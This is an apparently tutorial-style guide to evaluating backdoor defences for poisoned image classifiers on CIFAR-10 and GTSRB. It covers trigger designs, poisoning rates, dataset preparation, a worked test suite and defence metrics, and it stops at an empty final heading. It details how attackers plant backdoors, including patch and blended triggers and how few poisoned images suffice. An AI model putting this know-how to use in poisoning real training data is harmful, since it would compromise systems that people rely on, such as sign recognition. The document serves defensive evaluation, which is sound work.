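# Testing backdoor defences for poisoned image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

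## What a backdoored image classifier is and where a defence can act

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bird", "truck" or "stop sign". A backdoored classifier works normally on ordinary pictures, but when a picture carries a particular change, called the trigger, it returns a label chosen by the attacker, called the target label. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means altering a small share of the training images. That share is the poisoning rate. The network learns to respond to the trigger while it learns the ordinary task. The model's owner has little reason to suspect a backdoor, because people check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training, and none of those images carries the trigger.

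*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a small patch could serve as a trigger. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) did the same with a faint picture mixed into the whole image, an attack now known as Blended. Defences followed a year later in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) and *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018). *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", takes these four works as the starting point for a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences.

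### One photograph, from stamp to wrong label

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small photographs. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's home page for the collection, lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. Each image belongs to only one of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and each class has exactly 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

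Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label planes as birds. The attacker takes a training photograph of a plane and stamps a small patch on it, say a three-by-three block of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which changes nine of the image's 1,024 pixels. The attacker then changes the label from "airplane" to "bird" and adds the stamped picture to the training set. The attacker does the same with a few hundred more planes, and the victim trains a network on the whole set in the normal way. The trained network still returns "airplane" for a new photograph of a plane, but it returns "bird" if the attacker stamps the same patch on that photograph.

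Gu and colleagues add the stamped copy to the training set and leave the original in place. The network therefore receives the same plane twice, once plain with the label "airplane" and once stamped with the label "bird". Because only the patch differs between the two images, the easy way for training to reduce errors on both is to adjust the network's weights so that it detects the patch.

Gu and colleagues worked on handwritten digits and American traffic signs, and Tran and colleagues later applied the same attack to CIFAR-10. In one example, they marked images of planes with a single grey pixel, which could pass for a bit of cloud, and labelled them as birds. With 250 poisoned images, equal to 5% of the size of one class and about 0.5% of the training set, their networks classified around 90% of marked test images as the target label. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 92–93%,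 the same as for a network trained on clean data.

A single network can learn both to classify clean images and to respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues explain this by picturing two networks, one that recognises objects and one that detects only the trigger, with a third that uses the second one's output whenever the trigger is present. An attacker who cannot change the victim's architecture cannot build this, but training can find weights that make a single network behave the same way. In their digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. Tran and colleagues give a reason to expect such responses. Because the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label, training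 amplifies it from layer to layer. The amplified signal is also a weakness of the attack, because a defender can look for it.

In their traffic-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues put a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on images of stop signs and relabelled them as speed limits. The resulting network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photo as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

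### Which classes, which labels, which trigger

Attacks differ in which labels triggered images receive. In an all-to-one attack, triggered images from every class get the same target label, so a stamped cat, ship or truck is classified as a bird. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target, normally the next class in the list, so a stamped airplane is classified as an automobile, and a stamped truck, the last class, as an airplane. The plane-to-bird example is narrower than either, with one source class and one target. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 such pairs on the ten digits. They also tried an all-to-all attack, in which the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of stamped digits.

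In an all-to-one attack, the trigger alone determines the predicted label, and all the poisoned images have the same label. In an all-to-all attack, the network must still recognise the object before it can shift the label by one, and the poisoned images are spread over every class. A defence that looks for a single class that behaves oddly may therefore fail against an all-to-all attack.

Attacks also differ in whether they change labels. The attacks described so far are dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker stamps an image and relabels it. Someone looking through the "bird" images has a fair chance of noticing a plane among them. In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids this risk by stamping only images that already belong to the target class, here real birds, and leaving their labels unchanged. A network can already recognise a bird by its shape, so training puts less pressure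 on it to use the patch, and the attacker usually has to do something more to make the trigger effective. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, calls these two types "label-inconsistent" and "label-consistent", respectively.

Blended is the second baseline because its trigger is so unlike a patch. Where a patch overwrites a few pixels completely, Chen and colleagues change every pixel a little. If x is the original image and k is a pattern of the same size, the triggered image is

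$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. At α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. Chen and colleagues used two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. They also noticed that the attacker can use two strengths: a low α in the training set, where a person might look at the images, and a higher one at test time, where a stronger pattern makes the attack succeed more often.

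The Blended attack was tested on face recognition, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker was assumed to know neither the victim's network nor its training data. Injecting 115 blended images could be enough for a success rate above 80%. Testing against both BadNets and Blended gives a quick first check on a defence, since a method that depends on the trigger being small and local may work against BadNets but fail against Blended. Later attacks slightly warp the image instead of adding a pattern, or add a pattern computed from a model.

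### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an image with a small, carefully computed change that makes an honestly trained network give the wrong answer. To make an adversarial example, the attacker searches the finished network for a weak spot, typically with a separate search for each image. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger first and then arranges for the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody tampered with. Liu and colleagues distinguish attacks at inference (when the finished model is in use) from attacks at training.

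A defence against backdoors therefore need not work against adversarial examples, or vice versa. Tran and colleagues point out that a network hardened against all changes up to a certain size would also resist any trigger within that size. But a trigger that can set one pixel to any value lies far outside that limit. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to outlast adversarial examples, reasoning that neural networks are meant to recognise a property of an input and respond to it in a particular way.

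Some faint patterns, known as universal adversarial perturbations, change an unpoisoned network's output on most images they are added to, so they behave much like a backdoor trigger. A tester can check for this by applying the trigger to a network trained on clean data. If that network also returns the target label, the poisoning did not cause the result.

### Why CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, cut the images in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) from about ten hours of daytime video they filmed from a car on German roads in 2010. The dataset has 43 classes of sign, some of which differ only in a digit. According to the benchmark's page, *GTSRB dataset*, the images range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, and researchers commonly rescale them to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial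 Training* (2023) reports 39,209 training and 12,630 test images, with more than 2,000 images in some classes and 200 in others.

Because of GTSRB's class imbalance, the same poisoning rate can produce quite different shares of poisoned images in the target class. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 1% is 500 images. If the attacker takes them from other classes and relabels them all as birds, about one "bird" in eleven is poisoned. On GTSRB, a rate of 1% is 392 images. They make up about one in six images in a class with 2,000 genuine images, but outnumber the genuine images almost two to one in a class with 200. In the smaller class, a defence that searches for a suspicious minority fails because the poisoned images are the majority. Two GTSRB results at the same rate may therefore come from quite different attacks, and readers can't tell unless the testers state the target class.

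Each physical sign in GTSRB appears in a run of 30 pictures taken as the car approached, and neighbouring pictures in a run can be nearly identical. Stallkamp and colleagues therefore kept each run entirely within either the training or the test data. If a defender sets aside 300 trusted images by taking whole runs, those images show only ten physical signs.

Backdoor researchers probably use these two datasets for practical reasons. Both are free and come with a fixed test set, so results from different groups are at least roughly comparable. Stallkamp and colleagues built GTSRB because most earlier work on traffic signs used private data, which prevented such comparisons. The images are also small, so training is quick. This matters because a defence study needs many trained networks, at least one and preferably several for each combination of attack, poisoning rate and architecture. Wu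 and colleagues ran 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. GTSRB also lets researchers study the stop-sign attack with 43 classes of sign, whereas Gu and colleagues sorted their American signs into three.

Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder dataset. They call the small datasets toys. That criticism seems fair when testing stops at these datasets, but less so when it only starts there, since a test on CIFAR-10 can expose a failing defence with little computation.

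### The four places where a defence can act

A defender can act before training, by examining the training set; during training; after training, by examining or repairing the model; or at inference, by screening each incoming image. What the defender has access to often limits these options. For example, someone who downloads a trained network cannot clean its training data.

Defences on the training set suit a defender who has collected images from an untrusted source and will do the training. The defender needs the suspect images and their labels, and gets back either a list of images to discard or a cleaned dataset. Some methods also require a clean reserve set, a small number of images the defender has good reason to trust. Spectral Signatures, by Tran and colleagues, doesn't need one. It trains a network on the suspect data and takes each image's latent representation, the vector of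 activations that the image produces in an inner layer. Within each class, it finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, removes the images that lie furthest out along it, and trains again from scratch. The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, which in practice is a guess.

Wu and colleagues class this method as a defence that acts after training, because it trains a network before it cleans anything. They place a similar method, Activation Clustering, before training in their text but after training in their table. It is simpler to sort such methods by what they evaluate, and both evaluate training images.

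A defence that acts during training starts from the same suspect dataset, but the defender must also control the training procedure. The aim is a network that learns from poisoned data without acquiring the backdoor. Wu and colleagues write that these defences usually replace ordinary training with several steps that pick out suspicious images and adjust the weights, either at the same time or in turn. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, uses the training loss, which measures how badly the network still does on each image, to find suspicious images. About a third of the defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues act during training.

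Nearly 60% of defences act on the finished model. The defender needs the network's weights and, for most methods, a reserved set of clean images, but not the training data. Some of these defences detect whether the model has a backdoor, and occasionally reconstruct the trigger, while others repair the model. Liu and colleagues designed Fine-Pruning, a repair method, for a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network but does not trust the firm, and who has only the model and some held-out clean images. The customer runs these images through the network, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes the least active neurons first, stopping when accuracy on clean images falls too far. The hope is that the neurons that are inactive on clean images are the ones the backdoor uses. The customer then briefly trains the network further on clean data,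 because Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor share neurons with the ordinary task.

Screening at inference leaves the backdoor in the model and tries to stop anyone from using it. The defender must be able to run the model on incoming images. Many methods again need a clean reserve set, though SCALE-UP, from Wu and colleagues' catalogue, needs only the model. The defence accepts or rejects each image, or in some designs returns a corrected label. It must do this while the system is running, so a method that takes several seconds per image may be useless in a car, however accurate it is.

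## Choosing the attacker and building the poisoned datasets

Testing a backdoor defence starts with deciding what the attacker can control. A data-poisoning attacker can change training images and perhaps their labels, but somebody else trains the network. This attacker has to choose a trigger beforehand and rely on the network learning it during training. A training-controlling attacker trains the network and hands it over, so they can adjust the trigger and the network's weights together. Wu and colleagues sort every attack in their benchmark into these two categories.

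### Why a data filter needs a data-poisoning attacker

In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) define a data-poisoning setting in which the attacker sees the clean training set and can make any change to fewer than half of its images. The defender receives only the resulting mixture, with no clean copies and no information about the trigger, and must return a subset that is safe to train on. They also require that the trigger not change the predictions of a network trained on the untouched images.

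*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes an attack for someone who controls training. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, alongside the classifier to produce a different trigger for each image. Each time an image comes up in training, it has a 10% chance of receiving its own trigger and the target label. It has another 10% chance of receiving a different image's trigger while keeping its true label, which teaches the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images. Otherwise, the image is left unchanged. The selection is random each time, so the same image can be treated differently whenever it comes up, and its trigger also keeps changing because the generator is still learning.

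A filter has no fixed set of poisoned images to find here. The customer also never receives the training data, which is why Nguyen and Tran leave out defences that examine it. A tester could still try a filter by freezing the finished generator, saving a set of stamped images and giving those to the filter. But a new network trained on the saved images was not trained together with the generator, so this is a different and possibly weaker attack. If the filter catches it, the tester should report the result as one about a data-poisoning attack that uses Nguyen and Tran's triggers.

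*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) gives an even clearer case. The attacker first trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, then continues on only clean images at a low learning rate so that the backdoor survives when the customer later trains the network further. Inspecting the second-stage data would not reveal the attack, because none of those images are poisoned.

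Data-poisoning attacks are more flexible for testing. The tester can give the poisoned data to a filter, or train a network on it and give that network to a detector or a repair method. Attacks that require control of training suit only defences that examine the finished model or screen its inputs. Seven of the 20 attacks that Wu and colleagues catalogue, including the image-warping attack WaNet, are of this kind.

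The choice of attacker also determines when the code adds the trigger. Most training procedures augment the images by randomly cropping or mirroring them, so that the network sees more variety. A data-poisoning attacker supplies stored images, so the trigger must be added before augmentation, and a random crop may then cut off a patch in the corner. Wu and colleagues suspect that augmentation is why their networks learned the small BadNets patch unusually slowly. If the code adds the patch after cropping, the attacker has some control over the training procedure, whatever the paper calls the attack.

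### From a poisoning rate to a number of images

Wu and colleagues use five poisoning rates, and the table below gives the number of images for each. The third column assumes an all-to-one, dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 that poisons only images from the nine non-target classes.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned share of the target class, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images, GTSRB |
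|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1% | 39 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 5% | 196 |
| 1% | 500 | 9% | 392 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 33% | 1,960 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50% | 3,921 |

At a 10% poisoning rate, half of the images labelled "bird" are poisoned, so even on CIFAR-10 they are no longer a minority in their class. However, Wu and colleagues found that some repair methods work better at 10% than at 5%, so a higher rate is not always harder to defend against.

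Papers may calculate poisoning percentages from different totals. Jin and colleagues count poison as a share of one class, so their "5%" in a one-source attack on CIFAR-10 is 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set. Their all-to-one attack also uses 250 images, spread over nine classes. Their all-to-all attack poisons 5% of every class, which is 2,500 images. Because "5%" can mean either 250 or 2,500 images, readers have to convert it before comparing the results with those of other papers.

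The attacker's choice of images also matters. Most studies draw them at random, and Wu and colleagues report that attack success often varies a lot between draws. They compared random selection with three rules based on how confidently a clean network classifies each image. The selection method made little difference at a 10% poisoning rate. It mattered more at 1%, but no rule was reliably better than random selection. A tester should therefore save the list of poisoned images and repeat each attack with several draws, particularly at low poisoning rates.

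### The ceiling on clean-label attacks

A clean-label attacker can poison only images from the target class, so the size of that class limits the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, each class has 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, so the limit is 10%.

A clean-label attack at the 10% ceiling on CIFAR-10 leaves no clean example of the target class in the training data. Wu and colleagues ran one such attack at 5% and at 10%, and the undefended network's accuracy on clean images set aside for the defender was 99% at the lower rate and 92% at the higher. They attributed the drop to a poorer fit to clean data. The lack of clean target-class examples may explain the poorer fit, since a network trained without them could lose up to ten points of overall accuracy on that class alone. Half the target class, or 5% of CIFAR-10, is a more sensible maximum.

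On GTSRB, the ceiling depends on the size of the target class. In the version Jin and colleagues used, classes range from 150 to 1,500 images out of 26,640, so the ceiling ranges from 0.56% to 5.6%. The full training set gives much the same range. A clean-label attack therefore can't poison 1% of the training images if it targets one of the rarest signs, or 10% with any target.

Jin and colleagues tested a clean-label attack in which the attacker first distorts each target-class image heavily, making its content less useful for identifying the class, and then adds patches. They ran it only on CIFAR-10 because the ready-made poisoned images they used do not exist for GTSRB.

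### Preparing GTSRB

Papers give different numbers of training images for GTSRB. Wu and colleagues report 39,209, Nguyen and Tran 39,252, and Jin and colleagues 26,640. Nguyen and Tran's count is 43 higher than Wu and colleagues', probably because it includes annotation files. According to *GTSRB dataset*, each of the 43 class folders contains one such file.

The smaller figure, 26,640, seems to come from the dataset's history. Stallkamp and colleagues divided the images into 50% for training, 25% for validation and 25% for the final test. Institut für Neuroinformatik (2011), which hosts the benchmark, later merged the first two parts into the official training set. Since 26,640 is about half of the total, Jin and colleagues probably trained on the original 50% training portion. The smaller training set may partly explain why they report about 94% accuracy for an unpoisoned network, while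 Wu and colleagues report 98% for the same architecture. A tester should print the number of images the software loads before calculating any rates.

Resizing an image after stamping it can change the trigger's size. A three-pixel patch on an image 222 pixels wide shrinks to less than half a pixel when the image is reduced to 32 by 32, while the same patch on an image 15 pixels wide grows to more than six pixels. Stamping after resizing avoids this. Many of the original images are not square, so resizing stretches them unless the tester pads or crops them first. The images include a border of about 10% around the sign, which is roughly three pixels wide after resizing, so a small patch in the corner covers background. Cropping to the sign's outline first puts the patch closer to the sign, and the study should mention the crop.

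Random mirroring is routine on CIFAR-10, where a mirrored truck is still a truck, but it gives some GTSRB images the wrong label. A mirrored "turn left" sign becomes a "turn right" sign, which is a separate class in GTSRB. The network then trains on wrong labels that no attacker planted, and these could confuse a filter that looks for mislabelled images. *Balanced GTSRB (224x224)*, an edited copy of the dataset, adds generated images to the small classes without using mirroring. On either dataset, mirroring also moves a patch from the right-hand corner to the left.

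### Target labels and the clean reserve set

Many studies use label 0 as the target. Pham and colleagues do so on every dataset, and Nguyen and Tran's targets, the airplane on CIFAR-10 and the 20 km/h limit on GTSRB, are both label 0 in the usual numbering. This is harmless on CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size. But the 20 km/h limit is one of the rarest signs in GTSRB, and poisoned images easily outnumber genuine ones in that class, so a GTSRB test needs at least one rare and one common target. For their one-source attack on CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues used eight combinations of source class, target class and trigger, which makes their results less likely to depend on one lucky pair.

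Researchers commonly reserve 5% of the training images as a clean set. Wu and colleagues give this much to methods that retrain the network, and Pham and colleagues set aside the same share. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, which is a lot for a defender who is assumed to be unable to trust the data. Running the defence again with 500 would show how much it depends on the size of the clean set.

Whether the network has already trained on the reserved images also matters. Wu and colleagues measured 99% accuracy on their reserved images, while a clean network of the same type scores 93.65% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so their network had probably seen the reserved images in training. They suggest that further training on images a network already fits well will barely change its weights. A defender with trusted images from elsewhere might therefore do better than a test with previously seen images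 indicates. It is safer to remove the reserved images before poisoning and training, and to calculate the poisoning rate from the images that remain.

The tester has to make this division because the standard loader, PyTorch's *GTSRB*, has only a training and a test split. Taking the reserve from the test split would let the defence train on images later used to measure its success. On GTSRB, the reserve should consist of whole runs of 30 pictures, because a near-copy of a reserved picture could otherwise remain in the training set, possibly with a trigger on it. One run per class comes to 1,290 images, or 3.3% of the training set. The rarest classes lose a much larger share of their images, since they have only a few runs each.

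### Showing that the attack works without a defence

The tester has to train the undefended network and measure its attack success rate first. A rate of 8% with the defence is a good result if the rate was 99% without it, but if it was 10%, the defence has done almost nothing because the attack had already failed.

Nguyen and Tran do this before they try any defence. On CIFAR-10, their attack succeeds on 99.32% of triggered images, and clean accuracy is 94.65%. On GTSRB, the figures are 99.84% and 99.27%. Both clean accuracies are at least as high as those Wu and colleagues report for unpoisoned networks of the same type, so a customer who tested only ordinary images would not notice the backdoor.

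Attack success varies between draws, so the tester should measure it on every poisoned network. It makes sense to set a minimum success rate in advance, perhaps 90%, and to list the attacks that fall below it separately. Those results are still informative about the attack, but they should not count as successes for the defence. At this stage the tester should also try each trigger on a clean network.

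### Toolkits

The first version of BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues in 2022, had eight attacks and nine defences. The 2024 preprint lists 20 attacks and 32 defences, as does the journal version, published in August 2025.

Its design follows the two attacker models. One part of the code takes clean images and produces a poisoned dataset, and another takes clean images and an architecture and produces a backdoored network. Defences accept either the dataset or the network, sometimes with a few clean images. A user can run an attack alone, a defence alone, or both in sequence. To add a new data-poisoning trigger, the user writes a function that turns one image into another, and the code selects and relabels the images. The project also offers its poisoned data and trained networks for download, which saves much computing and lets two groups test on the same backdoor.

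Wu and colleagues ran 12 of the 20 attacks against 16 of the 32 defences in the catalogue. Testing every pairing at five poisoning rates on four datasets and four networks would make 15,360 tests, but they report 11,492, so about a quarter are missing. The clean-label ceiling must account for some of these. Wu and colleagues also left out methods that were hard to reproduce or had too many settings to adjust, so a defence's absence from the benchmark is little evidence about its quality.

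TrojanZoo is older and smaller, with eight attacks and 14 defences by Wu and colleagues' count. They say it is the project most similar to their own, but they consider it harder to learn because its code relies on layers of classes that inherit from one another. BackdoorBox is another open-source Python toolbox that implements both attacks and defences.

A tester should report the version of the toolkit used, because two recent papers that both name BackdoorBench may have run different code. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026), a study of datasets with very unequal class sizes, still builds on version 1. The licence can also matter, since BackdoorBench's documentation permits only non-commercial use.

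### One test suite, written out

The suite below applies these choices to both datasets using PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer network that Jin and colleagues, Nguyen and Tran, and Wu and colleagues all use. SIG is a clean-label attack that adds faint, wave-like stripes to the whole image, and Input-aware is Nguyen and Tran's attack.

| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Official training images | 50,000 | 39,209 |
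| Clean reserve set, removed first | 2,500 (250 per class) | 1,290 (one run of 30 per class) |
| Images left for training | 47,500 | 37,919 |
| Preparation | None; images are already 32 by 32 | Resize to 32 by 32, then add the trigger |
| Augmentation | Random crops and mirroring | Random crops only |
| Dirty-label triggers, all-to-one | 3-by-3 patch, bottom right; Blended at α = 0.2 | The same |
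| Poisoned images at 1% and 5% | 475 and 2,375 | 379 and 1,896 |
| Target labels | Airplane, cat | 20 km/h (rare), 50 km/h (common) |
| Clean-label attack | SIG on half the airplanes (5% of the training set) | SIG on half the 50 km/h signs (about 3%) |
| Training-controlling attack | Input-aware, target airplane | Input-aware, target 20 km/h |

The tester uses eight dirty-label attacks on each dataset, combining two triggers, two poisoning rates and two target labels. Training each attack with three random draws gives 24 networks. The tester also trains three networks each for SIG, Input-aware and a clean baseline, which brings the total to 33 per dataset and 66 overall. The tester runs filters against only the dirty-label and SIG attacks, but runs model detectors, repair methods and input screens against Input-aware as well. Before running any defence, the tester measures all 66 networks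 and sets aside each backdoored one whose attack success rate is below 90%.

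## Measuring whether a defence works

A defence has to stop the trigger from working without making the classifier worse at its ordinary task, so a test needs to measure both. If the defence flags suspicious images or models, the test also needs to count its hits and false alarms.

### Attack success, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images outside the target class that the network assigns to that class when the trigger is added. If the target class on CIFAR-10 is "bird", the tester adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images that don't show a bird and calculates the share that the network labels "bird".

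When the target label is "bird", the tester leaves stamped birds out of the attack success rate (ASR) because "bird" is the correct answer for them. Suppose a repair removes the backdoor completely and the network then recognises 93% of birds. With the birds included, about 930 of the 10,000 stamped images still receive the target label, so the ASR can't fall much below 9%. Without them, it falls to about 1%, which comes from other images that the network mistakes for birds. On GTSRB, including the target class adds between half a percentage point and about six points, depending on how common the target sign is. If the ASR stays near 10% for every successful defence in a CIFAR-10 paper, the testers may well have forgotten to exclude the target class.

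Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, state that they remove test images that already belong to the target class before computing the attack success rate (ASR). *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) defines the ASR more loosely, as the fraction of test images that the network wrongly assigns to the target class. Taken literally, this definition keeps the target-class images in the total but never counts them as successes, which caps the ASR at 90% on CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set.

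Testing the trigger on a clean network gives a baseline for the attack success rate (ASR). *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) computes this baseline on the same triggered images used for the backdoored network. Subtracting it from the backdoored network's ASR gives the part due to the backdoor. If a strong trigger already sends 60% of images to the target class in a clean network, a repair that lowers the ASR from 99% to 60% has removed the entire increase caused by the poisoning.

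Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without a trigger, from all classes including the target. On GTSRB it can hide a serious fault, because the rarest signs each make up only about half a percent of the images. A supposedly repaired network that never outputs "20 km/h", one of these rare signs, would have an attack success rate of zero for that target and lose only about half a point of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, never outputting the target class would lower clean accuracy by nearly ten points. Testers should therefore report accuracy on the target class separately.

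Robust accuracy is the share of triggered test images that receive their true label. A low ASR does not guarantee high robust accuracy, because a network may stop labelling a stamped plane "bird" and label it "ship" instead. Wu and colleagues point out that ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and that any shortfall is the share of triggered images given a third label. This holds only if both measures exclude images from the target class, since a stamped bird labelled "bird" would otherwise count towards both. In their tests the shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10, larger on GTSRB, and larger still on two datasets with 100 and 200 classes, since more classes mean more possible wrong labels.

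### Combining the measures into one score

Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rate (DER) to rank defences on ASR and clean accuracy together:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{drop in ASR}) - \max(0,\ \text{drop in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

Both drops compare the network before and after the defence, written as fractions. The score runs from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues added the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the drop in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

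$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{rise in robust accuracy}) - \max(0,\ \text{drop in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

Suppose a backdoored network has an ASR of 99% and clean accuracy of 93.65%, the clean accuracy Wu and colleagues report for normal training on CIFAR-10. A good repair might lower the ASR to 5% and clean accuracy to 90%. The drops are 0.94 and 0.0365, so the DER is (0.94 − 0.0365 + 1) / 2, or about 0.95. The table adds three other outcomes, with invented but plausible values for robust accuracy.

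| Outcome | ASR | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defence does nothing | 99% | 93.65% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Good repair | 5% | 90% | 85% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Backdoor gone, but many triggered images get a third label | 5% | 90% | 60% | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Ruined network that outputs random labels | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.13 |

DER gives a slightly higher score to a network the defence has destroyed than to one left alone. It rewards a one-point drop in ASR as much as it penalises a one-point drop in clean accuracy, and a network that outputs random labels scores 10% on both. RIR penalises the destroyed network, but it still gives 0.50 to a defence that does nothing, which looks like a middling result to anyone who expects the scale to start at zero.

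In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, Activation Clustering cut clean accuracy from 91.82% to 48.84% against BadNets but still had a DER of 67.12 (reported as a percentage), because the ASR had fallen to 16.57%. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on clean images) kept accuracy at 92.48% against Blended but left the ASR at 82.22%, for a DER of 57.26. It is impossible to tell from these scores alone that the first network misclassifies about half of clean images while the second still has its backdoor.

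Doubling a DER and subtracting 1 gives the net gain, which is easier to interpret. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that its best method for screening images one at a time has an average DER of 0.63 at a 0.1% poisoning rate, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method. The net gains are 26 and 18 points out of a possible 100, so neither method is very effective at that rate.

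DER also depends on how strong the attack was before the defence was applied. Zhu and colleagues' repair method cut the ASR of an all-to-all BadNets attack from 74.42% to 1.03% with almost no loss of accuracy, but its DER was only 86.69. With that starting ASR, the highest possible DER was about 87.

Errors in the undefended network's accuracy and ASR also carry over into the DER. Two of Zhu and colleagues' tables report the same result for fine-tuning against the SIG attack (accuracy 90.47%, ASR 5.74%), but one lists the DER as 96.06 and the other as 93.98. The tables have different undefended figures for SIG, and the undefended figures for several attacks in one table match those for a neighbouring attack in the other, so a column is probably misaligned.

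*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) expands DER as "Defense Efficacy Rate" and prints the formula with the drops in ASR and clean accuracy swapped. This version gives −0.95 for the good repair above, although the stated range is 0 to 1. The swap is most likely a misprint, but when comparing scores across papers, it is safer to recompute them from the ASR and clean accuracy.

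It is better to compare defences directly on clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). A tester can set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy in advance, reject any defence that exceeds it, and rank the rest by ASR. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* applies such a limit to pruning, which stops once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%.

### Detectors that flag images

Some defences give each image a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned images that the defence flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. Accuracy is of little use, because a defence that flags nothing is 99% accurate on a dataset with 1% poison.

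Suppose an attacker poisons 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and a filter catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. The filter flags 475 poisoned images and 2,475 of the 49,500 clean ones. Of the 2,950 flagged images, only 16% are poisoned, and 25 poisoned images stay in the training set.

Precision depends on the poisoning rate. With the same two error rates, it is 68% when the attacker poisons 10% of the images and less than 2% when the attacker poisons 0.1%. In a test with equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, it would be 95%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the testers also report what share of the images were poisoned.

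AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how rare poisoned images are, so it can be high even when precision is poor. If the scores of clean and poisoned images follow normal distributions with equal variance, the filter in the example has an AUROC of 0.99.

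On the same bell curves, raising the threshold until the false positive rate is 1% increases precision to 46%, but the filter then catches only 83% of the poisoned images and leaves 84 in place. A paper on a filter should therefore report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1%, alongside the AUROC.

None of these figures measures whether the backdoor survives. The 25 remaining poisoned images make up only about 0.05% of the filtered training set, but they may be enough. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 after adding a faint chequered pattern to just 20 images without changing their labels. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025), a BadNets patch reached 99.92% with only 50 images. A weaker trigger might fail with 25 images,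 so whether the backdoor survives depends on the trigger as well as the number of poisoned images.

The tester therefore has to train a new network from scratch on the filtered data and measure its ASR and clean accuracy. Clean accuracy matters because the filter removed 2,475 good images. If most of them came from one class, that class could lose nearly half its training data. For comparison, the tester can train another network after removing 2,950 images at random, which would leave about 470 of the 500 poisoned images.

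### Detectors that judge whole models

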